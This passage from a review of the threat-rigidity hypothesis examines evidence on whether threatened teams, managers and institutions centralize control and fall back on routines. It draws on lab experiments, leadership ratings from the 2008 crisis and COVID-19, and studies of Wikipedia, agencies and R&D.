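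Threatened teams reported that their leaders exerted more control (d = 1.17) and led in a less participative way (d = 0.76). Their e-mails also contained less deliberation (d = 1.05). Here d is the difference between the two groups of teams in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. With so few teams, the true differences could be much smaller or larger. The reported p values match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On a two-tailed test, the difference in participative leadership would narrowly miss the usual .05 threshold.

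These results, unlike those from the Navy school, favor closure by leaders. But the leadership ratings come from questionnaires, and people worried about fainting may experience the same instruction as more controlling than they otherwise would. The e-mail measure avoids that problem but doesn't show why teams deliberate less. They may do so because the leader discourages deliberation, which is closure by the leader, but also because the other members would rather be told what to do or because everyone is preoccupied with their breathing.

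Threatened teams also coordinated less well and made far more errors in their evacuation plans (d = 2.06). We can't attribute the errors to tighter control, because the threat changed several things at once. For example, members of threatened teams missed more of the relevant information in their own messages, which can lead to a bad plan even if the leader consults everyone.

In a second experiment, Kamphuis gave some teams of officer cadets a short training session before the exercise. The session explained each role and had members discuss how to combine what they knew. Across the 58 teams, threat impaired coordination and members' awareness of who knew what, but only in teams without the training. These outcomes concern how a team combines its knowledge, so they don't show whether the training also kept leaders from taking over.

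### Uncertainty and time pressure

A threat usually makes people uncertain as well as afraid, and the uncertainty may itself affect a group's structure. In *To centralize or not to centralize*, Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989) examined how threat and uncertainty affect a group's structure and performance. Kamphuis cites this work to support the claim that threat constricts control.

Researchers who compare a crisis with normal times can mistake the effect of uncertainty for the effect of threat. If the crisis group centralizes, its members may have turned to one person because they didn't know what was going on, and might have done so even with nothing valuable at stake. At Calder, the department heads might look to the managing director for an explanation of the missing orders long before anyone fears for the firm.

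In *Autocracy Bias in Informal Groups Under Need for Closure*, Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2003) studied the need for cognitive closure, which Baldner and Pierro define as the desire for stable and certain knowledge. Anyone in a group may have this motive, so it differs from a leader's closure to advice. Some people have more of it than others, and circumstances can also increase it.

In their first experiment, Pierro and colleagues measured this need as a personality trait. In groups whose members were high in it, control of the conversation was more unequal, and members with an autocratic style were more dominant and influential than less autocratic members. In the second experiment, they used time pressure to create the need and mapped the relationships within each group. Under time pressure, participation, centrality and prestige were more unequal, and the other members thought the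 people at the center had more influence over the group's decisions.

The experiments show that a group without an appointed leader can become more autocratic when its members want a quick and certain answer, but this is only indirect evidence about threat. A group with ten minutes to choose a restaurant is under time pressure but not under threat. Time pressure alone may explain the change, as it may in a crisis.

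Unequal shares of the conversation also don't show who caused the inequality. The talkative members may have interrupted the others, or the others may have been glad to let them decide. *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006) connects a high need for closure with encouragement of autocratic leadership, pressure toward uniform opinions, and rejection of people who deviate. This suggests that members want someone to take charge and that those who object are punished. Both would make one person more central.

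A group with no accepted leader may also respond to threat by fighting over who leads. *Tug-of-War* (2018), a dissertation on power struggles in teams, proposes that members who feel threatened may seek power to protect themselves. It predicts power struggles when a team faces a threat and its structure encourages members to cope individually. If Calder's department heads each have their own budget and bonus, a fall in orders may set them against one another. The 1981 model also allows for conflict in threatened groups, but attributes it to blame and an expectation of defeat, whereas the dissertation emphasizes how the team is organized.

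### Whether the methods explain the conflict

The kind of danger can't easily explain why Kamphuis's leaders tightened control while the higher-ranking Navy students became more receptive, because both experiments led participants to expect physical harm that never came. Driskell and Salas wondered whether groups behave differently when doing the task well removes the danger, as it does for a crew dealing with an engine fire. Neither experiment worked this way, since choosing the right pattern would not have kept out the tear gas and a good evacuation plan would not have restored the oxygen.

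Driskell and Salas also suggested that group size matters. In a large organization, a leader under stress can centralize decisions and rely on a few trusted subordinates. In a small team, the leader may listen to everyone because the team members are the only source of information. Kamphuis's results count against this idea, at least as a full explanation. The leaders in his study had only two teammates, each of whom knew things that nobody else did, and the threatened leaders still exerted more control.

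Sole responsibility is a more promising explanation. The stressed Navy students knew that only their own answers would count, which gave even the higher-ranking men a reason to share responsibility. In Kamphuis's study, the only threat was the expected loss of oxygen. A leader who fears blame may want other people's agreement, while one who fears fainting may want to finish quickly. An experiment that varied danger and responsibility separately could test this.

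The leaders in the two studies also had different jobs. Kamphuis's leaders had to coordinate two people, so they could give orders, ignore suggestions or cut short a discussion. A Navy student who outranked his partner had no orders to give. He could express control only by keeping his own answer, and he had little reason to insist on it in a guessing task. The Navy researchers could therefore observe whether he changed his mind, but not whether he led in a more controlling way.

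Differences in measurement may account for much of the rest. A leader could hold fewer discussions and give more orders, yet yield more readily when a teammate openly disagreed. That leader would look closed on Kamphuis's questionnaire and receptive on the checkerboard task. The measures used by Pierro and colleagues would capture something different from either, since a person can be at the center of a conversation by asking questions as well as by giving instructions.

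The evidence that followers defer to their leaders under threat is more consistent. Hamblin, Torrance, and Driskell and Salas all observed this, using different tasks and kinds of stress. The evidence that leaders become less open to input is weaker because it comes mainly from 26 teams in one experiment, while results from Torrance, Lanzetta and the Navy study suggest the opposite. A better test would give a team an appointed leader and a problem with a correct answer, and divide the necessary facts among the members. Researchers could then count how often members share what they know, how often the leader asks for it, and how often a correct objection changes the plan.

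## Whether managers and institutions centralize in real crises

An experiment that puts a team of strangers under threat for an hour can't show what happens when a recession or an epidemic hits an organization whose members have worked together for years and expect to continue. Researchers have studied real crises through ratings of managers, editing records, interviews and the history of governments. These sources often measure different kinds of control, so their results are hard to compare.

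### Authority, supervision and influence

Formal authority is the right to decide, which usually comes with a position. Daily supervision is how closely managers instruct and check the people below them. Actual influence is the effect someone has on what the organization does, whether or not they have the right to decide.

Formal authority, control of daily work and influence over decisions can all change in a crisis, and not always in the same direction. When orders fall at Calder Boilers, the managing director takes over the approval of purchases, so formal authority moves up. She then spends so much time on invoices that she stops visiting the workshop, and the foremen run their shifts as they like. The head of finance has less formal authority than before but more influence, because only he knows how much cash is left and she approves almost everything he recommends.

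A researcher who read Calder's approval rules would conclude that the firm had centralized, but one who surveyed the foremen would conclude that it had loosened control.

### Managers before and after the 2008 crisis

The largest study of the 2008 financial crisis mainly measured daily supervision. Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis (2019), in *Tightening the leash after a threat*, compared subordinates' ratings of their managers in 2007 and 2009. The ratings covered more than 20,000 managers in 980 organizations and 36 countries. The consulting firm Korn Ferry Hay Group had collected them before its management training programs. On average, five subordinates rated each manager on a scale from 1 to 6.

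Subordinates rated their manager's directive leadership on five statements, such as whether the manager expected them to follow instructions precisely, required detailed reports and supervised them very closely. Only one, that the manager makes most decisions for employees, directly concerned who decides.

Directive leadership rose by 0.043 points after adjustment for managers' age, gender, education and other characteristics (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.075). If one of a manager's five subordinates scored one of the five statements one point higher, the manager's score would rise by about this much. Stoker and colleagues called the effects relatively small.

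They also pointed out that directive leadership rose by an average of only 0.014 points a year between 2005 and 2014. But at that rate it would have risen by about 0.028 points from 2007 to 2009, so the crisis may explain only part of the already small rise between those years.

Participative leadership did not change significantly. This score measured whether managers involved subordinates in decisions, kept them informed and sought their input. Stoker and colleagues took the lack of a rise as support for the threat-rigidity hypothesis, but the support is weak. If influence had become concentrated in managers, the score would probably have fallen. Subordinates instead described managers who gave slightly stricter instructions and sought as much input as before. The two styles are compatible, since a manager can ask for everyone's opinion and also demand detailed reports.

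Formal authority may even have moved down the hierarchy in some firms. Stoker and colleagues cite economic research by Aghion, Bloom and others, who found that organizations hit harder by the 2008 crisis decentralized more.

The collapse of international trade had hit manufacturing hard, and directive leadership rose 0.086 points more there than in other sectors. The estimated rise in those other sectors was only 0.020 points and not statistically significant.

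The researchers had expected an additional rise in financial firms too, but did not find one. The University of Groningen's *Leaders did react, but didn't change* (2018), a summary by two of the three researchers, states that the crisis had no significant effect on leadership in the financial sector. But the article's estimates support the view that leadership changed about as much in financial firms as elsewhere. Taken at face value, they imply a rise of about 0.037 points in finance. Stoker and colleagues suggested that government rescues had protected financial firms from the effect, but these firms may not have differed from others.

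The rise also varied with power distance, the degree to which people in a country accept hierarchy and unequal power. In a country with average power distance, directive leadership rose by 0.042 points. The estimates imply a rise of about 0.081 in a country one standard deviation above the average and almost none in a country one standard deviation below it. Stoker and colleagues interpreted this as managers falling back on the leadership style already normal in their country.

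A deeper national recession, however, did not bring a larger rise. The researchers found a weak relationship in the opposite direction, which disappeared when they left out India. This fits poorly with the idea that a greater threat produces tighter control, although national growth is a crude measure of the threat to a particular firm. Many of the organizations were multinationals, which depend less on any one country's economy.

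### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The 2008 study had no control group, because the crisis could have affected every organization in it. Subordinates rated managers as slightly more directive in 2009 than in 2007, but other changes between those years, rather than the crisis, might explain the difference.

The crisis could also have changed leadership without making managers more rigid. Stoker and colleagues noted that firms may have laid off managers and left the rest with more subordinates each. A manager with twelve subordinates instead of six may give more instructions to keep track of them. The researchers had no data on this.

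Most of the managers rated in 2009 were also different from those rated in 2007. A firm that still pays for management training during a recession may differ from one that has stopped, and it may send different managers. Stoker and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 114 organizations with ratings from both years. Directive leadership rose by the same 0.043 points, so a change in the participating organizations probably doesn't explain the average result. The differences by sector and power distance were less certain in this group, reaching significance only at the 10 percent level.

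Worried subordinates may also have experienced the same instructions as more controlling, which is also a problem with Kamphuis's questionnaires. Some may have wanted firmer direction, since earlier studies cited by Stoker and colleagues found that crises increase support for directive leaders among subordinates.

A stronger design would compare similar organizations, only some of which faced the threat. Stoker and colleagues suggested studying natural disasters, which may damage one firm and spare another like it.

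### Managers during COVID-19

The same team repeated the study for the pandemic, with more detailed data. *The pandemic that shocked managers across the world* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2022) used monthly ratings from Korn Ferry for 2019 and 2020. The full sample included about 28,500 managers in 48 countries.

Garretsen and colleagues used a version of difference-in-differences. Researchers using this method usually take the change in a group that experienced an event and subtract the change in a group that didn't. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the remainder is the effect of the event. The pandemic reached almost everyone, so Garretsen and colleagues compared managers with different degrees of exposure. They expected directive leadership to rise more in countries with more COVID-19 deaths per capita, in sectors where fewer people could work from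 home, and among lower-level managers.

They also predicted an overall rise in directive leadership. The results matched this prediction in the first lockdown, from March to the end of May 2020, but not over the rest of the year. The table compares the team's results for the two crises, in points on the six-point scale.

| Comparison | Directive leadership | Participative leadership |
|---|---|---|
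| 2007 with 2009 | Rose by 0.043 | No significant change |
| January 2019–February 2020 with March–May 2020 | Rose by 0.097 | Fell by 0.038, significant only at the 10 percent level |
| January 2019–February 2020 with March–December 2020 | No significant change | Rose by 0.073 |

Directive leadership rose more than twice as much in the first lockdown as it had after 2008, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. In a separate analysis of June to December, directive leadership stayed the same or fell, while participative leadership increased.

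Garretsen and colleagues gave more weight to the first lockdown because, they argued, ratings from June onward increasingly reflected how governments and organizations had responded to the pandemic, as well as the pandemic itself. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to the spring, since a lockdown is a government response. The short window also has fewer observations. Only 1,734 of the 14,591 managers in that comparison were rated during the lockdown.

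The researchers described the overall rise as an association, since they did not know how leadership would have changed without the pandemic. They were more willing to infer cause from the differences between groups. Directive leadership rose more in countries with more deaths. It rose by about 0.18 points in sectors where few people could work from home, but did not rise in sectors where many could. It also rose more among lower-level managers than among senior managers, though this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

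Even these comparisons leave room for other explanations. Researchers who use difference-in-differences normally check that the groups were changing in similar ways before the event. Garretsen and colleagues couldn't do this, because the number of ratings varied too much from month to month. Deaths also don't measure a purely external threat, because they depended partly on how governments and employers responded.

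The result for working from home may reflect opportunity more than fear, because managers can't easily supervise people at home. The researchers had predicted the difference for this reason, but it means that the smaller rise among office managers doesn't show that they felt less threatened. Managers in factories and warehouses also had to enforce new rules on hygiene and distance, which presumably required more instructions even if they were calm.

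The 2008 result for power distance did not recur. During the first lockdown, directive leadership did not rise significantly more in countries that accept hierarchy, and over the longer period from March to December it fell in those countries. The earlier result may therefore have been specific to the financial crisis, or due to chance.

The consulting firm Korn Ferry reports in *reflections on pandemic leadership* that directive leadership also rose during the Brexit referendum, while participative leadership did not change. This resembles the 2008 result more than the overall 2020 results.

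*Responsible autonomy*, an interview study of knowledge professionals who worked from home during the pandemic, shows that managers handled the change differently. One participant left her job partly because her manager began asking for timesheets that covered every hour of the day. Others felt that their managers trusted them, and trust tended to replace control where managers had no formal means of checking on people.

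Supervision could also tighten again when people went back to the office. In *A social-ecological model of working from home during COVID-19*, a public-sector employee described people who had been free to organize their own work at home and were "being dictated to" on their return. Such accounts show that supervision can change a good deal while everyone keeps the same job and formal rights, though they can't show how common either experience was.

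### Chinese Wikipedia after the 2005 block

Work can also become concentrated in a few people when nobody has the authority to take it over. On 19 October 2005, the Chinese government blocked access to the Chinese-language Wikipedia from mainland China without warning or explanation. The block lasted almost a year, during which volunteers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and other places could still edit.

In *Shocking the Crowd*, Zhang, Livneh and colleagues (2017) treated the editors of each article as a group and compared the year before the block with the year after. Some articles had depended heavily on mainland editors and others had none, which gave the researchers the kind of comparison that the 2008 leadership study lacked. They measured the shock to each article as the share of its earlier edits that blocked editors had made.

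Experiments had given mixed results, so they wanted to study a real threat to groups with a past and a future. They counted the work of Argote, Turner and Fichman among the experiments that found no centralization, although Kamphuis cites it as support for centralization.

Wikipedia does not publish where its registered editors live, so Zhang and colleagues inferred who was blocked. They looked for people who had stopped editing during the blocks and wrote mostly in the simplified characters used on the mainland. They tested the method on anonymous editors whose internet addresses revealed their location. It identified all the mainland editors, but about a quarter of the people it placed on the mainland lived elsewhere.

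The researchers measured centralization with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when every editor makes the same number of edits and rises as a few editors make a larger share of them. They adjusted it for the number of editors and edits. The coefficient measures how unevenly edits are distributed, which is related to influence over an article but isn't the same thing, since one person might correct fifty commas while another rewrites the introduction in a single edit.

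The data covered 49,945 articles, about 22,000 of which had lost at least one editor to the block. On average, centralization changed no differently in these articles than in the rest. Among the articles that lost editors, larger losses came with larger increases in centralization until blocked editors accounted for about half of the earlier edits, after which the increases became smaller. At the peak, the fitted curve is about 0.10 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for articles that lost almost nobody. It returns to about that lower level for articles that lost nearly everyone.

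Zhang and colleagues attributed the decline to newcomers. When blocked editors had made more than half of the edits, most of the people who worked on the article afterward were usually new to it. They had not experienced the shock, so they had no reason to respond to it. The researchers concluded that the results support threat-rigidity for groups that suffer a moderate shock.

Simple arithmetic could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose two people write most of an article and a few others make small corrections. If the block removes one of the main writers, the other's share rises even if she edits only as much as before. The article has become more centralized, but nobody has taken control, and the remaining editor may not feel threatened.

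The researchers also measured conflict, as the proportion of edits that undid someone else's edit. This proportion fell by 2.2 percentage points in articles that had lost editors and rose by 2.5 points in the others, where it had already been rising before the block. Conflict should fall if threatened groups unite. But the articles with mainland editors had already been more contentious, and if those editors had disagreed with editors in Taiwan or Hong Kong, the block would have removed one side of the argument.

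### Hospitals and governments

Senior managers in Italian healthcare organizations concentrated decisions during the pandemic, but they differed in how many people they included. Romiti, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare organizations in crisis context*, interviewed 49 chief executives of local health authorities and independent hospitals. The executives turned from strategic questions to operational ones, focused on only a few areas of their organizations' work, and concentrated decision-making in time and space.

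Romiti and colleagues compared the executives' accounts with three models of how top managers decide, in which the chief executive decides alone, decides alone after hearing advisers, or decides jointly with the top management team. The executives involved others to different degrees even though they were managing the same crisis, and Romiti and colleagues linked these differences to each executive's vision and background.

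An organization can therefore concentrate its decisions and still share them. A hospital that settles everything at one meeting each morning has concentrated its decisions, whether three people attend or fifteen. The interviews also show only how the executives saw their own decisions. Their subordinates might have described the same meetings differently, particularly those no longer invited.

Some managers closer to the wards had less time to supervise staff. Participants in *Nurse leaders' experiences of remote leadership in health care* reported that immediate superiors could not lead properly because the pandemic and a shortage of nurses took up so much of their energy. These superiors spent most of the day giving guidance or organizing resources. A hospital could therefore move decisions to the top while its nurses received less day-to-day leadership, though the two studies covered different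 organizations and don't show both changes in one hospital.

Political scientists have long discussed whether governments centralize in a crisis. In *Crisis Decision Making*, 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) reconsidered the already well-known thesis that administrative decisions become centralized in crises. They focused on small decision-making groups, intervention by central government, and doctrines about how governments should act in a crisis.

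Centralization can take several forms in a crisis, and evidence of one doesn't show that the others occurred. A prime minister can rely on six close advisers without taking power away from a city or province. A national ministry can take over a province's response to a flood and then run it through a large committee. A crisis doctrine specifies who should decide but doesn't establish who did.

The American government's decisions in the 1990–91 Gulf War illustrate how officials can influence a decision even when the president has the authority to make it. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* tested several theories against the case. It found that presidents were most powerful in crises, and when setting the agenda and choosing among options. Bureaucratic politics, in which government agencies bargain to protect their own interests, mattered less in a crisis but still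 best explained how officials formulated the options.

A president can therefore make the final choice while other people decide the options. An official who leaves an option off the list may affect the outcome more than an adviser who argues against it in front of the president. As with the radio hubs at the World Trade Center, a chart of formal authority would not have shown everyone with influence.

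### How long centralization lasts

The increases in directive leadership seem to have been temporary. According to the University of Groningen's summary, managers returned to their pre-crisis level within one or two years of the 2008 crisis. The article itself reports only that the rise was no longer statistically significant from 2010 onward, which could mean either that the effect had disappeared or that the estimate had become less precise.

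The timing fits a response to threat. Stoker and colleagues noted that fear of another Great Depression was probably strongest in 2009, and that signs of recovery had appeared by 2010. They also extended the comparison to include years up to 2011, but it can't establish how quickly the effect faded. The estimates did not differ significantly from the original one, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.04 points in either direction, roughly the size of the rise itself.

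In 2020 the rise disappeared faster, after the first lockdown. Garretsen and colleagues suggested that the threat had eased, at least for a time, and that managers had grown used to leading from a distance. Both probably happened over the same months, so the ratings can't show which mattered more. Most ratings also came from different managers each month, so the study tracked averages rather than individual managers.

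Other kinds of centralization last for different lengths of time. At the hedge fund described earlier, most changes in who talked to whom disappeared within a day or two. The Chinese Wikipedia study compared two whole years, so its results can't show whether editing became more concentrated for only a month or for the entire block. Romiti and colleagues cite crisis research in which centralization is typical of the early stages and decentralization can follow. They also cite work that associates central authority with severe crises and decentralization with milder ones.

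Formal authority may last longer than close supervision, because a manager can stop checking on people without announcing it, while a rule about who decides stays in force until someone changes it. By the following spring, Calder's managing director may be leaving her department heads alone again, but they may still need her signature to buy a drill. None of the studies of managers or editors tracked who had the right to make decisions, so their results can't settle this.

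## How threat sends organizations back to familiar routines

In the threat-rigidity hypothesis, narrowed information and tighter control matter because they lead an organization back to its routines. Most of the studies described so far measured only information or control. To find out whether a threatened organization becomes rigid, a researcher has to compare what it does under threat with what it did before.

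### How a routine survives

When less information reaches the people in charge, they may keep a routine going because they don't learn that it has stopped working, as when Calder's managing director no longer hears from her service engineers. Tighter control can have the same result even when everyone at Calder knows the discount is failing. The managing director now approves almost every purchase and has no time to work out new responses, so she signs whatever last year's procedure prescribes. Her department heads notice that she approves the usual proposals within a day but leaves unusual ones for weeks, so they stop making unusual ones.

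Either change can also break a routine. A managing director with full control can abolish a procedure that her department heads would have defended for years. If she has lost touch with her experienced staff, she may improvise because she doesn't know how the firm usually handles the problem. Routines can also persist without either change. A well-informed fire crew that makes its own decisions still follows its drill because that is what it has practiced.

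A measure of rigidity should therefore leave out information and control. If a researcher's rigidity score rose whenever employees lost influence over decisions, Calder's score would rise when the managing director took over purchasing, even if she then tried a new product every month. The study could not test whether tighter control leads to rigidity, because the score would already count tighter control as rigidity.

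Repeating a routine doesn't by itself show rigidity, because a firm whose procedures still work has good reason to keep them. The hypothesis requires that the organization would have changed more, or tried more alternatives, without the threat.

### New spending and old routines

In a 2005 study of newspapers facing digital publishing, Clark Gilbert distinguished two ways organizations fail to adapt. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what an organization invests in, and routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use those investments. Gilbert found that a perceived threat reduced resource rigidity but increased routine rigidity.

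Digital publishing was a discontinuous change, one that upsets a firm's assumptions about how it creates value and makes money. In *Change in the presence of residual fit*, a longitudinal case study of one newspaper, Gilbert (2006) observed that organizations typically don't respond to the opportunities in such a change until they see them as a threat. The response can then make the organization more rigid.

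One plausible reason is that a profitable newspaper doesn't much need a small new business, but it strongly wants to keep its readers and advertisers. Fear of losing them gives managers a reason to spend on the web, but it also encourages them to treat the website as a way to protect the printed paper. For example, a newspaper could hire fifty people for its website, have them post the morning's printed articles, and leave the print sales team to sell the site's advertising.

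According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a summary of later research from the business school ESCP, Gilbert considered perceived threat both necessary and sufficient to overcome resource rigidity. To overcome routine rigidity, he proposed a separate unit for the new business. The unit's managers could see digital publishing as an opportunity and develop their own ways of working without worrying about funding.

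A researcher who studied a newspaper's budget could therefore conclude that threat had made it change, while another who observed the same paper's newsroom could conclude that threat had made it rigid. Calder could likewise change what it invests in but keep its way of doing business. Its managing director, fearing a ban on gas boilers, might put £2 million into electric heat pumps but give them to the same sales team, which would offer builders the usual discount and judge the product by its daily orders.

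The distinction also applies to Hermann's example of the American Red Cross, which took up public health when its membership declined. It moved resources, but it would still have shown routine rigidity if it had run the new program exactly as it ran its older ones.

Gilbert's finding conflicts with one part of the 1981 model, which expects a threatened organization to conserve resources. The newspapers could invest in the new technology they faced, but a firm that has just lost a fifth of its orders may have no money for a new venture. Threat may therefore increase spending mainly when the organization still has money and the threat comes from something it can invest in.

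*Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021) tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with longitudinal data on German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies, and found cases that did not fit. FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed, in an entry named after Gilbert's article, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*.

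König and his co-authors concluded that "threat" combined two perceptions, namely whether managers expect a gain or a loss and how much control they think they have. In their cases, managers who expected an imminent loss loosened spending only when they perceived moderate control. Presumably, managers who think nothing will help see no point in spending, and those who feel fully in control see no need. Managers also committed resources when they expected a gain, provided they considered the change important and felt able to control it. This evidence suggests that a perceived threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for managers to commit resources.

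The replication also limits how far Gilbert's distinction can reconcile the evidence. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, resource rigidity could make routine rigidity worse, so the two did not always move in opposite directions. This makes sense, because a bookseller that won't pay for an online shop has little chance to learn how to run one. But König and colleagues built their revised theory from the same cases that had raised the problem, so it still needs testing on new ones.

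### Rigidity as employees experience it

*Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?* (Boon, Wynen and Verhoest, 2023) uses employees' reports of their agencies' routines, rather than direct observation, to study 34 federal agencies from 1998 to 2010. The threat was to an agency's reputation, which Luca Bellodi had estimated from the wording of speeches in Congress. For each three-year period, the researchers recorded whether the reputation ended lower than it began and how much it fluctuated.

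They measured rigidity using federal employee surveys. The questions covered whether employees felt encouraged to find better ways of doing things, whether the agency rewarded creativity, how much flexibility employees had in their work, and how satisfied they were with their involvement in decisions. Less favorable answers gave the agency a higher rigidity score.

The main analysis controlled for each agency's rigidity in the two previous years. Agencies with a declining reputation scored 0.062 points higher on rigidity than other agencies (significant at the 5 percent level). Fluctuation in reputation also predicted rigidity, with a coefficient of 0.882 (significant at the 1 percent level). If an agency's reputation scores were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 over three years, their standard deviation would be 0.1, and its predicted rigidity would be about 0.09 points higher than that of an agency whose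 reputation stayed constant. The combination of decline and fluctuation had no significant additional effect.

It's hard to tell whether these effects are large because the rigidity scale combines answers to different questions and has no natural unit, such as the number of procedures an agency changed. Employees might not notice a difference of 0.06 points.

The score also combines routine behavior with centralized control. An agency that stopped consulting its staff would score as more rigid even if it was reorganizing everything they did. Boon and his co-authors treat centralized decisions with little employee involvement as one characteristic of a rigid organization. That definition is reasonable, but it means their results can't show whether tighter control leads to more routine behavior.

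The survey questions come from only eight of the thirteen years, yet many agencies have a rigidity score for every year. The statistical model that combined the surveys seems to have filled the gaps, which may be one reason an agency's earlier scores predict its next score so closely.

Rigid agencies may also attract criticism because they serve people badly. Boon and colleagues acknowledged this and tested whether past reputation helped predict later rigidity in the 18 agencies with complete data. The result was significant (p = .029), which counts against the idea that the influence runs only from rigidity to criticism. However, something else, such as a change of administration, could affect first an agency's reputation and then its working climate.

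Fluctuation in an agency's reputation predicted rigidity even when the reputation was improving. The researchers suggest that a good reputation raises expectations that an agency may struggle to meet. But an agency that Congress increasingly admires may not expect harm, so the result may reflect uncertainty more than threat.

Amabile and Conti came closer to separating control from routine in their study of layoffs, because their questionnaire measured them on different scales. They proposed that centralization would appear as less freedom at work, and restricted information as less encouragement from the organization, supervisors and colleagues. Reliance on familiar routines would appear as more "organizational impediments". That scale covers risk avoidance and attachment to the status quo, but it also covers internal politics and harsh criticism, so it doesn't measure reliance on routine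 alone.

The company had more than 30,000 employees. Amabile and Conti surveyed a sample in January 1993, about four months before the chairman announced that it would cut 12 to 15 percent of the workforce. They surveyed new random samples in July 1994, when the company had made about 60 percent of the cuts; in December 1994, as the cuts were ending; and in May 1995. In total, 754 employees took part. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 4.

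| Scale | January 1993 | July 1994 | December 1994 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Productivity | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
| Freedom | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Organizational impediments | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| Challenging work | 2.95 | 2.64 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Support from the work group | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |

Between the first two surveys, creativity fell by 0.38 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Freedom declined and impediments increased by roughly half as much, as the hypothesis predicts. By May 1995, both had returned to about their original levels or slightly better, but creativity was still significantly lower than before the layoffs.

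Continued centralization or caution therefore can't easily explain the lasting loss of creativity. Challenging work and support from colleagues also remained low, and these are more likely explanations. An engineer who has lost her closest colleagues and her most interesting project may have fewer new ideas without becoming attached to old ones, so low creativity is a poor proxy for routine behavior.

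Employees who expected further cuts in their department, or whose work group had broken up, gave lower creativity ratings, while the size of past cuts did not predict the ratings. This fits the definition of threat as expected harm. But the three measures together explained only 4 percent of the variation in creativity.

The layoffs also changed who was left to answer. The company first offered incentives to retire early or leave voluntarily, and inventive people with other job offers may have been the most likely to leave. Creativity could then have fallen even if the people who stayed had not changed.

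### Changes in research and invention

Records of what firms invent avoid some of the problems with questionnaires. In the downsizing company, invention disclosures, in which employees report possible inventions, fell by 24 percent from the year the cuts began to the following year. The number of employees fell by 15 percent, so disclosures per employee fell by about 11 percent. Patent applications fell by only 12 percent, but they take longer to prepare. Amabile and Conti, who had totals for only two years, called this evidence suggestive.

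In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov (2025) used a legal change to study the same kind of behavior in many firms. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, an American court can stop someone from taking a job with a competitor if the job would inevitably lead them to reveal trade secrets. Fourteen states rejected the doctrine at different times. Each rejection made it easier for a firm's researchers to take what they knew to a rival.

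The researchers used difference-in-differences to study publicly listed US manufacturing firms between 1991 and 2015. They measured rigidity as lower R&D dynamism, meaning less change in a firm's research and development. As they predicted, dynamism fell when the threat of losing knowledge increased. It fell more in firms facing stronger competition, and less in firms that had spare money or were better able to absorb outside knowledge.

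The staggered timing is an advantage over the studies of federal agencies and layoffs. A national recession would affect firms in all the states, so it could not easily produce a fall that followed each state's rejection of the doctrine. A decline in local firms' inventiveness also presumably did not lead courts to reject the doctrine.

But the firms may have been acting sensibly. A new project is worth less if a competitor can hire the people who know how it works, so even a calm manager with complete information might start fewer projects, especially when competition is stronger. The effect of spare money fits threat-rigidity somewhat better, although a rich firm can also pay its researchers enough to stay.

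Asija and Ringov found that threat reduced change, whereas Gilbert found that it freed money for something new. The kind of threat may explain the difference. Digital publishing gave newspapers an obvious place to invest, but the possible loss of researchers doesn't suggest a new product. Managers also have limited control over whether their staff resign, and in the replication of Gilbert's study, rigidity was greater when people expected losses and felt they had little control.

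R&D dynamism also does not neatly match either of Gilbert's categories. A firm may hold its research budget steady while its laboratories change how they work, or move money between projects that all follow the same procedure. A researcher would have to study how the laboratories work to identify a return to routine.

### People who changed course more readily

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton began with individuals, and proposed that people under stress revert to their dominant response. Laycock's doctoral thesis, *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat* (2025), reports experiments that contradict this. Earlier researchers had often used a threat unrelated to the task, such as an upcoming speech. Laycock argued that this makes the threat a distraction, whereas a police officer facing someone with a knife has to consider the danger in each decision. The first experiments in the thesis therefore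 used a virtual world in which the threat was part of the task.

Threatened participants took longer to improve and still scored lower in the final trials. But a computational model of their choices indicated that they responded more to short-term rewards and were less likely to repeat a choice. They did badly without being rigid, perhaps because they gave up good options after a short run of bad luck.

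In another experiment, participants had to learn which choices paid off when the odds could change and a good choice could fail by chance. Models of such tasks commonly assume that people revise their estimate of an option after each outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose someone expects an option to succeed 60 percent of the time, and it fails. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.48, and with a rate of 0.5, it falls to 0.3. The faster learner will adapt sooner if the odds have changed, but will overreact if the failure was due to chance.

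Threat increased both the learning rate and the inverse temperature, which is higher when people more consistently choose the option they currently think is best. Threatened participants therefore changed their minds faster but explored less once they had decided, so they might have seemed rigid to someone who watched them only between changes of mind.

Other experiments suggest that threat makes people rigid in some tasks but not in others. Laycock describes one by Simonovic in which people who expected to give a speech were slower to abandon decks of cards that had once paid well but had become bad choices. In another, by Byrne and colleagues, people made better choices over time after a stressful test. Laycock suggests that Byrne's task was simpler, since the less predictable option was always better in the long run.

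### Rigid organizations with flexible members

An organization can become rigid under threat even if none of its members do. Calder's head of sales may see two weeks of poor figures and decide that discounts no longer work. Under the new approval rules, he needs the managing director's approval to change them. The managing director has forty requests to read before his, so the discounts continue.

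The people who share a routine also have to change it together. The factory can't switch to heat pumps until purchasing finds new parts and the engineers learn to install them. If each department waits for the others to change first, last year's procedure remains the only one they can all follow. Faster individual learning could make agreement harder, because department heads who revise their opinions every week will rarely all favor the same new plan at the same time. Without agreement, the firm will carry on as before.

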